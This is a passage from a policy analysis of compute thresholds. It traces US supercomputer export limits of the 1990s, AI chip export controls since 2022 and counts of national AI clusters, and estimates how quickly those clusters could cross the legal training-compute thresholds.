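GAO showed that most of the supply was American, so Washington still had something to withhold, but it did not show that Washington could have kept the computers from being resold. American companies exported 3,967 high-performance computers between January 1996 and September 1997, only 220 of them directly to tier 3. Officials in other countries said that they did not enforce American re-export rules on machines that had left the United States without a licence, and GAO could not determine whether any had been passed on improperly. Its findings therefore neither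 proved nor disproved the claim that the computers were uncontrollable.

By February 2000, GAO agreed that supplies were growing, partly because of American rules. Companies could sell processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China and Russia, and the government generally did not control the other parts needed to build computers with four or eight of these processors. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had similarly said in 1998 that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

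The strongest case that the limit was raised too early is from 2002, when it went to 190,000 MTOPS. The computers that were supposed to justify the increase had barely appeared, and GAO called the decision "analytically weak". The State Department admitted gaps in the President's report but defended the decision, saying the limit no longer controlled much because countries could link smaller computers together.

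### Clusters of ordinary computers

Clustering means linking many ordinary computers to perform like a supercomputer. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues thought clusters were impossible to control, since the parts were freely on sale and the software was free on the internet. They nevertheless left clusters out of the lower bound. Ordinary networks were ten to a hundred times worse, in data capacity or delay, than the links inside a purpose-built parallel computer. Clusters therefore did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction, where the processors must keep exchanging results. In most of the tests the researchers cited, performance improved with up to 8 or 12 machines, and few programs gained much from more.

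Networks and software soon improved. In its report of December 2000, GAO cited clusters of readily available parts that had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. Commerce's technical advisers had reported the figure in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed it in February 2000. Twenty computers of 3,500 MTOPS each would total 70,000 on paper, and a buyer in China could have imported all of them without a licence. Livermore's analysts estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their price, and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

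GAO concluded that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines. Its auditors interviewed officials at three weapons laboratories and four computer companies. Their report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, and an Indian facility was openly advertising its own clustered design while on the Commerce Department's list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programmes.

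The figure of 70,000 MTOPS overstates what such a cluster could do because it adds up the ratings of the parts and ignores the time the machines spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. Livermore found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. This was less of an obstacle where skilled labour was cheap, as in India and China.

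Officials still disagreed in 2002 about whether clusters had made control pointless. The State Department thought they had, while a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. GAO sided with Defense and argued that the new limit would give countries of concern machines they had struggled to build. This seems to conflict with GAO's conclusion two years earlier, but both can be true if a control that buyers can get around may still take up their time and staff and slow their work. Some problems could not be split among a cluster's machines, and industry experts estimated the market for the specialised computers that solved them at about 300 a year, few enough to track.

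### A measure that aged

MTOPS was a theoretical rating that depended mostly on a processor's clock speed. It left out the time to fetch data from memory and the speed of the connections inside the machine. Government officials, company representatives and academics who met in December 1997 found that delivered performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A computer rated at 20,000 MTOPS might therefore do more useful work than one rated at 30,000, even though only the second exceeded a limit of 28,000.

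The participants still considered the measure adequate for single processors and recommended a review every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts told GAO that it was no longer valid. But its error mattered less than the pace of change. The civilian limit for tier 3 was doubling about every 15 months, so a twofold error equaled little more than a year of growth. A perfect measure would have sorted similar machines more fairly, but officials would still have had to keep raising the limit.

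Commerce's advisers looked for a replacement measure. Counting processors would have been simple, but experts could not agree on what a processor was. They rejected a measure based on electrical power because two equally fast computers could score differently if their cases were different sizes. A standard test program might have worked better, but industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around it. None of these measures would have dealt with clusters.

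Other experts suggested a limit that would adjust automatically. GAO described a proposal from Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, to release computers built from any processor that had gone into mass production. Another proposal would have tied the limit to a place on the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Several years earlier, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and recommended indexing them, though it did not represent the main panel's views. An American official objected to the version based on sales because it had nothing to do with national security. An index can keep a limit current without anyone finding out whether the computers it releases are dangerous.

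### Raising the limit without assessing the risk

The 1998 defence act required the President to send Congress a report that was supposed to prevent that. GAO compared the August 2000 report with the 1998 Stanford study, which listed 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report mentioned 22. Of the 172 applications, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the new limit released to civilian buyers.

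Officials at the responsible Defense agency said they lacked the resources to do their own study, so they had taken three of the ten categories of use from the Stanford work. The Defense Department answered that computers were useful in almost every military activity and that the report had only given examples, which is a fair defense of the list. The Stanford researchers also cautioned that running a problem on a 25,000 MTOPS computer did not show that the problem needed one. But neither argument excuses the report for leaving out the effect on American security, which the law also required it to cover.

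One difficulty was that officials knew little about the buyers. The researchers had asked American security agencies which countries could make good use of fast computers, and for what, but received few answers. GAO had recommended an assessment of these questions in 1998, but found in 2002 that the Defense Department still had not completed one.

The Energy Department showed that an assessment was possible, at least for nuclear weapons. In June 1998 it concluded that faster computers would help China's weapons programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. India and Pakistan could use machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS better than before, because their tests that May had given them data. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers. The 1996 reform had released some of these computers two and a half years before the department reported its findings.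 In 2001, when the licence limit for China was already 85,000 MTOPS, the department judged that Chinese weapons designers would gain significantly from an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS.

An assessment would not have made widely sold computers easier to control, but it could have helped the government understand what it was giving up. GAO therefore also asked the Defense Department to determine what countermeasures the United States might need against the military programmes that the exported computers would help. The Commerce Department replied that the best countermeasure was to ensure that American forces had good computers.

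### Denying a machine and overseeing a developer

Export limits and AI oversight laws both set a numerical threshold, but for different purposes. An export limit lets officials refuse to let a machine leave the country. They get only one chance to do so, and refusal works only if the buyer has no other source. A law such as California's SB 53 lets the developer keep its chips and train its model, but attaches duties to the training run. Those duties continue afterwards, and the developer can't escape them by buying its chips abroad. Setting the threshold too low also does less harm under an oversight law, because the developer only has extra paperwork, while an exporter can lose a sale.

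Faster, cheaper chips affect AI compute thresholds too, since falling prices bring more developers over a fixed threshold. But while export officials ended up trying to ban goods that anyone could buy, an AI regulator would receive more notifications than it could read.

Goodman and colleagues' two bounds can be adapted to AI models. The lower bound becomes the training compute of ordinary commercial models, which are too numerous for a regulator to examine one by one. The upper bound is the least compute that can produce a seriously dangerous model. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the lower bound, and better algorithms reduce the upper one, as they did for military software in the 1990s. If the two cross, no fixed threshold can separate the models that need attention from those that do not. This could happen, but whether it is happening depends on how fast each bound moves and whether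 new dangers appear only in the largest models.

Clustering badly weakened the export limits, but it is much less of a problem for a threshold on training compute. Officials rated each computer alone, so a buyer could legally acquire twenty and link them. If a law instead counts the total operations in a training run, the total is the same however many machines share the work. A threshold on the size of a single facility, such as the one in President Biden's order for reporting large clusters, does have the old weakness, because an owner could divide the chips between several buildings. For training runs, the danger is that a regulator may not notice a run spread over scattered hardware. How serious that danger is depends on how well training works over slow links, which only experiments can settle.

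Total FLOP is also sounder than MTOPS in one respect, because a developer can count the operations its model used instead of relying on a theoretical rating. But just as MTOPS lost accuracy when designers improved parts of a computer that the formula ignored, total FLOP will lose accuracy as researchers improve methods that a count of operations ignores. We can't predict how quickly from the MTOPS record, since it concerns hardware.

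A government can study the risk before it revises a threshold, so the failure to do so was institutional. The 1998 act shows that a legal duty to report may not prevent that failure. An agency without staff or information could fill the yearly reviews in the state AI laws with market forecasts too. AI regulators should at least know more than export officials did, because the developers they oversee must publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

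A national cluster removes most of that advantage, because the government that owns it does not have to report to a regulator in another country. Other governments may then have few options except blocking chip exports to it.

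## Performance limits on AI chip exports since 2022

The United States has tried to block exports of the fastest AI chips to China since 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for them. BIS said China was using advanced computers in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The method resembles the supercomputer limits, but far fewer companies can supply AI chips than could supply computers in the 1990s.

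### The first limits and the chips made to fit them

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two limits. Its processing performance, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

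The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either figure. It cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. Slower links hamper training because thousands of chips each hold part of one model and must keep exchanging results, but engineers can recover some of the lost speed with better software.

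The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in the spring of 2025 that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the U.S. government stopped its sale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and on a later Nvidia chip designed for China, the H20. The quality of the models surprised many American policymakers.

### Total processing performance and performance density

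BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023. Exporters had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) accepted that the old unit was ambiguous. The new rule dropped the test of link speed, as National Law Review (2023) explains, and measured chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

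MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which counts as two operations and is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The A100 can perform 156 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. It can perform twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Handling shorter numbers therefore doesn't raise a chip's TPP, though it had distorted MTOPS ratings.

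The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The formula uses the area in square millimetres of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. It counts only silicon made with modern processes, roughly the 16-nanometre generation and later. The A100's die covers 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.

A limit on performance density stops manufacturers from avoiding the limit on TPP by splitting up a chip. A manufacturer could divide a design with a TPP of 8,000 into four chips of 2,000, each well under 4,800, and let the buyer connect them. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as the original's. The law firm Wiley gives combining many small chips as an example of what BIS wanted to prevent (*BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor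 Equipment*, 2023).

The rule uses the two measures to define two categories. The stricter one covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes the lower category as less powerful chips that developers could still use to train large AI systems. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Companies selling chips in this lower category could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they needed a licence, much as computer makers did after 1998.

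The new limits also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia made a slower version for China, with a TPP of about 4,700, because the rule exempted chips below 4,800 that were not meant for data centres. Export limits in the 1990s came to cover ordinary office computers, but so far the consumer products affected by the new limits are the most expensive gaming cards.

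### The H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It would have entered the lower category with a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2, so it was 1.3% below one limit and about 9% below the other.

Nvidia gave up most of the arithmetic speed but kept fast memory and fast links, as its published specifications show:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
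|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

TPP and density leave out memory speed, as MTOPS did. Memory speed matters most in inference, which means running a finished model. To produce each word, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. IFP estimated that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, although the H100 has more than six times its TPP. Inference has also become part of developing models, since companies use existing models to write training data, and in reinforcement learning a model must produce many answers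 for grading.

The Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. IFP argued that the sale was probably illegal under a separate rule, which forbids exports for use in a Chinese "supercomputer" above a set speed. To stay under that speed, the buyers would have had to divide the chips among about 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700. IFP also thought that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably broken the rule already. It relied on indirect evidence such as model sizes and training times, which shows how little officials could see of the chips after export.

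Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the H20 under the supercomputer rule. In July 2025 the company said officials had promised to license sales again.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published a much wider set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could receive chips with few restrictions. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. Most other countries faced a cap of 790 million TPP each until the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the cap, and companies that met security conditions could apply for their own allowances. The tiers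 limited how much computing power a country could accumulate, rather than the speed of each machine as in 1996, so buyers could not avoid them by linking smaller machines.

Under the cap, a government that put 790 million TPP into one cluster and used 40% of its peak speed could still have completed a run of 10^26 operations, the American threshold for training runs, in about two months. The rule would have limited the size and number of national clusters in these countries without keeping any of them below that threshold.

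Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) also lists controls on the weights of closed models, which developers keep private. Exporters needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, so training compute set an export limit as well as triggering reporting duties. Models with published weights were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open model, even if their training exceeded 10^26 operations. The capability level at which the control applied would therefore have risen as open models improved.

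The rule never took practical effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not completed the steps to rescind it. BIS finally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026. There is therefore no practical evidence of whether a country cap or an export limit based on training compute would have worked.

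Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Sellers could have read the May 2025 announcement as lifting the licence requirement in those countries. BIS (2026) did not clarify until its guidance of 31 May 2026, a year later, that sales to companies with Chinese headquarters still needed a licence wherever the buyer was, under a requirement that predates the Diffusion Rule.

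### Case-by-case sales of the H200

The government relaxed its policy towards China itself in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the 4,800 limit but told officials to review applications for certain faster chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. A chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory speed is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the government had, as in 1999, set the limit just above a product it was willing to let companies sell.

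The licence conditions are stricter than those of the 1990s. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and must name any remote users in China and seven other listed places. The buyer must keep military users off the chips. A buyer that rents the chips out also needs approval from BIS to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not cover.

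For each product, the computing power exported to China may not exceed half of what American customers have bought. This discourages another chip like the H20, since a chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore no allowance. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. Tang and Tran doubt that officials can enforce the conditions inside China, where buyers can move chips after import or hide behind shell companies. The Chinese government also limits the trade. It has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, and has told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they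 need them.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and for years American export law did not prevent this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another alert by Wiley, BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Tang and Tran called cloud access the easiest alternative for buyers who could not import the chips.

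BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. The rule still regulates the chips, not the rental service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide that much have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

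Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years for 10^26. BIS has therefore set its limit far below the size of cluster the AI laws are aimed at, which leaves room for error. Members of Tang and Tran's working group had warned that if a customer could split a job among ten clusters, a monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it.

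According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also addresses splitting directly by adding together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network as one system. This clearly improves on the MTOPS limits. It is less clear how the rule treats a customer that rents from several unrelated owners and connects the machines itself, since no single exporter or owner may know the total.

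The news site AIAIAI.FYI's item on the rule, *SemiAnalysis* (2026), relies entirely on the chip research firm of the same name. By early December, the firm had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. If that is roughly right, Chinese customers had been renting AI computing power on a large scale.

### Why these limits may last longer

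The best argument that AI chip limits will outlast the old ones is that buyers have few other suppliers. Nvidia and AMD design most of the advanced chips on the open market, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, which three companies make in large quantities. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Buyers can't assemble an H100 from parts on general sale, as anyone could with a fast computer in the 1990s.

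The TPP limit has therefore stayed at 4,800 for four years, while the TPP of Nvidia's best chips rose from about 5,000 to roughly 40,000. Officials tightened the rules around the limit in 2023 without cutting off many ordinary customers. The civilian MTOPS limit, by contrast, was out of date well before officials raised it in 1999.

China's own production has not filled the gap. IFP estimated in 2025 that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, ran models at about 60% of the H100's speed, and that Huawei had parts for only about a million of them. IFP therefore concluded that the Ascend did not meet the US legal test for foreign availability. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek has some reason to blame the export limits, but its choice of weakened chips is consistent with the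 complaint.

Having few suppliers helps only if they know who their customers are. Huawei obtained more than two million chip dies from TSMC through shell companies. It also stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory because news of the planned controls leaked nearly six months before they began in December 2024. BIS has since required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is subject to export controls, and the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption.

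Smuggling may have been larger still. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for about a million H100s. The estimate comes from one firm and could be far off. But a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so even a tenth of the estimated chips would be enough for several such runs at once.

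That calculation matters more for AI oversight than whether the limits "work". The limits seem to have made large-scale computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, which is what an export control can reasonably achieve. They cannot keep a determined state or a large company below 10^26, because a single training run needs such a small part of the total. Earlier problems have also recurred, with Nvidia designing chips to fit the limits and officials losing track of chips after export. This time, officials have had time to respond to several of these problems before a mass market made the limit pointless.

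### Effects on national clusters

Since the government dropped the Diffusion Rule, no American rule has capped the total computing power that a friendly or neutral country may buy. Licensing still affects who owns that computing power. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. It exempts buyers with American headquarters, subject to reporting. A Brazilian ministry would therefore need a licence for chips that an American cloud company could install in the same city without one. The exemption favours American-owned data centres over national clusters in those five countries, and American regulators can also reach companies with American headquarters more easily.

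States can't easily turn to Chinese chips instead. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on the day BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could itself violate American export law. A government that buys these chips could expose the companies that help run its cluster to penalties.

Export controls probably push China towards building its own clusters. Tang and Tran argue that each new condition on chips or cloud services gives a country more reason to rely on sovereign compute, partly because screening users raises fears of foreign spying. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the remote-access rule by training at home and using foreign data centres for inference. India developed its Param computers in a similar reaction to export restrictions. This shift makes a compute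 threshold harder to enforce, because a data centre in Malaysia has billing records and American suppliers, while a state-owned cluster in China may have neither.

Export licences could offset part of that loss. The H200 rule already makes exporters collect the names of remote users, and it restricts where trained weights may go. BIS could add a duty to report training runs above a set number of operations, which would cover a foreign government's own cluster, as the New York and Illinois laws do not. BIS has not done so, and the H200 rule does not require disclosure of how much compute a buyer uses to train a model. Such a condition would bind only buyers who still want American chips, and checking it would require the kind of access that China refused American inspectors in the 1990s.

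## Counts of national AI clusters and the reach of threshold laws

A reporting condition on American chip licences would help only where American chips power the clusters that worry regulators, so it matters which states have large clusters and who runs them. No complete list exists, because researchers have counted clusters from public announcements, chips from customs records, state projects from government statements and cloud sites from the providers' websites, and each method misses something. American companies are far ahead in every count, but several public clusters could pass 10^25 FLOP in about two months or less. Whether any law would then apply depends mostly on who trains the model and whether they release it.

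### Epoch AI's counts of clusters and chips

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a list of about 500 AI clusters, which Epoch AI now maintains. They searched the web and older lists for clusters from 2019 to early 2025, then looked up each one's chips, owner and location. To be included, a cluster had to be on a single campus and at least 1% as fast as the fastest one running at the time. The United States had about 75% of the listed clusters' combined speed and China 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80%, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%.

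The list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, because it depends on what owners publish. It includes about half of the clusters used for the 25 largest known training runs, so a regulator relying on it to find large runs could miss the rest. The data on China are the weakest. In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) withhold the names of Chinese clusters and round their figures. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese total as a lower bound and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they knew too little about its plans.

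Customs records show more completely where chips go, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. According to an October 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Using the same data, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but they were slower.

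Customs records show where a chip crossed a border, but the chip may have moved on. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. That figure excludes the chips that Epoch AI knows Chinese customers rent abroad.

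Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks the buyers instead, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These figures show who owns the chips, but not who uses them or where they are, so chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. The entry for China covers companies based there and does not separate out what the Chinese state owns. None of Epoch's counts therefore measures how much computing power governments control.

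### Government projects and cloud regions

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), comes closest to a count of national clusters. It lists 185 projects as of June 2026. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategy and substantial public money for domestic computing, models or data. About 110 of the projects (59%) are for infrastructure such as data centres. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

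The number of projects is a poor measure of computing power, because each project counts once whatever its size. The count includes Adastra2, a French machine with 112 AMD chips that would need about seven years to perform 10^25 operations at 40% of its peak speed. Spending is a better guide, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. But CNAS warns that the totals combine money already spent with signed contracts and statements of intent.

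Researchers at Oxford University instead counted the places where customers can rent AI chips. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, checked the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies and recorded which chips each "cloud region", or group of nearby data centres, offered. They found AI chips in 30 countries. Seventeen had Nvidia's A100 or H100, which suit training, and the other 13 had only older chips better suited to running finished models. A 2025 repeat of the survey added three European companies and found 132 AI regions in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

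The Oxford method can't show how many chips a region has, and cloud companies keep that number secret. The method also leaves out clusters that states or companies reserve for their own use. The 2023 count found no AI chips in the cloud in Finland or the United Arab Emirates, although LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips, is in Kajaani, Finland.

The TOP500 list of scientific supercomputers ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, so, like the APP export measure, it doesn't show how fast a machine could train an AI model. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that a Chinese national supercomputing centre took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 billion billion operations per second.

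### Announced and running capacity

The largest national projects are still plans. Epoch AI lists a campus in Abu Dhabi that is to have 5 gigawatts of power by about 2030. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, and American companies are to help run it. Epoch estimates its speed on 16-bit numbers at 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, a hundred times that of the fastest cluster in March 2025, Elon Musk's Colossus in Memphis. Epoch based the estimate on the campus's planned power supply and completion date, and calls it very rough.

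The Abu Dhabi government already has a working cluster, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which Oracle runs. It has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, with a combined speed of about 10^19 FLOP/s. The planned campus would be about 2,000 times as fast, so a combined total would give almost no idea of the emirate's current computing capacity.

South Korea has a similar gap. Investors plan a 3-gigawatt site in the country's southwest for 2028. Epoch estimates the site's capacity at 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s and classes it as private. The Korean government's best-documented training effort so far used at most 1,536 chips.

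### How long national clusters would need

The table uses the chip-day arithmetic from the first section, with every chip running at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's GH200 and H200 each peak at about 10^15 FLOP/s, its Blackwell chips at about 2.5 × 10^15, and LUMI's AMD chips at about 3.8 × 10^14.

| Cluster | Owner or sponsor | Chips | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
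| JUPITER, Germany | EU and German governments | about 24,000 GH200 | 12 | 120 |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Abu Dhabi government | more than 4,000 Blackwell | 29 | 290 |
| Isambard-AI, England | UK government | 5,448 GH200 | 53 | 530 |
| LUMI, Finland | EU and European governments | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 63 | 630 |
| SK Telecom's training cluster, South Korea | Company, on a state-funded project | 1,536 H200 | 190 | 1,900 |
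| Humain, first phase, Saudi Arabia (announced 2025) | State-backed company | 18,000 Blackwell | 6 | 64 |

Four running public clusters could each reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two months or less, but only JUPITER could reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 within half a year. Planned clusters would greatly shorten these times if governments build them. At Epoch's estimated speed, the Korean site would perform 10^26 operations in about 14 hours.

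SK Telecom has published details of A.X K1, the model it trained on the Korean cluster in the table, so we can use it to check the method. The company built the model for the science ministry's national model programme. Pre-training took about 73 days, on 1,024 chips at first and 1,536 by the end. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, pre-training used between 2.6 × 10^24 and 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The other way to estimate training compute is from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number) for each token (a fragment of text), two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them on any one token, and its training text came to about 10 trillion tokens. If the company went through the text once, the total is 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or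 about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two results differ by less than a factor of two, and both are well below 10^25. SK Telecom used 8-bit numbers, which its chips can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but doubling the first estimate still leaves it under the EU threshold. Outsiders can make these estimates only because the company disclosed the length of the run and the size of the model, and a defence ministry would probably disclose neither.

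### What the arithmetic leaves out

The times in the table assume that a government gives its whole cluster to one run. In practice, JUPITER, LUMI and Isambard-AI serve many research groups. A project with a tenth of JUPITER would need four months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than three years to reach 10^26, by which time its model would be badly out of date. But a government can quickly reallocate the machine, so sharing gives much less protection against large training runs than a shortage of chips would.

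Getting enough data is harder. To use 10^26 operations in one pass over 10 trillion tokens of text, a model would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters, fifty times as many as A.X K1. A developer could repeat the text, though each further pass tends to improve the model less, or it could buy or generate more.

Failed runs and preparation also take time. SK Telecom's pre-training took 73 days of a project that lasted about four months, so even a run that went well filled only about 60% of the schedule. A less experienced team would lose more time to crashes, bad settings and restarts. It would also have to hire engineers who have trained large models, and companies with much bigger budgets compete for them.

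These omissions make the times too short for most governments. But training in 8-bit numbers could cut them by up to half, and good software can get more than 40% of a chip's peak performance, which would shorten them further. The table therefore shows which clusters could physically cross a threshold, but not how likely governments are to try.

### Whether governments want to train frontier models

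Leicht, who writes about AI policy for countries other than the United States and China, argues in *Datacenter Delusions* that most countries building national AI clusters have no clear purpose for them. Leicht sees four sensible reasons to build AI computing at home. A state might want to run a few sensitive systems itself, run all of its economy's AI, train specialised models for purposes such as defence, or train models that compete with the best. In mid-2025 most national projects were aiming for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years, but Leicht found few plans to use them for ambitious training.

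Most countries with a model project in the CNAS index adapt an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to local languages and data. Of the 25 projects that name their starting point, 14 use Meta's Llama. Another 21 projects train their own models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, but CNAS classes those models as below the frontier.

Still, Leicht was comparing these countries with the leading companies, and the legal thresholds are much lower than that standard. At 40% of peak, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, and a cluster of 500,000 would take six days. Clusters that Leicht considers too small to matter commercially could therefore support training runs above every threshold now in law, even after the omissions above. Most of these states remain below the thresholds because they lack interest, and a war or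 a cut in access to American models could create that interest much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

The United Arab Emirates is the strongest counterexample, and Leicht also treats it as an exception. If its deal with the United States went through in full, the country could have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and perhaps 20 million in the 2030s, some 5 to 10% of the world's supply. Leicht expects the Emirates to rent most of this out, like an oil exporter. Its customers could include governments that recognized the importance of AI too late to build their own clusters. Such a government could then train a large model without owning a cluster, so a count of national clusters would not include it.

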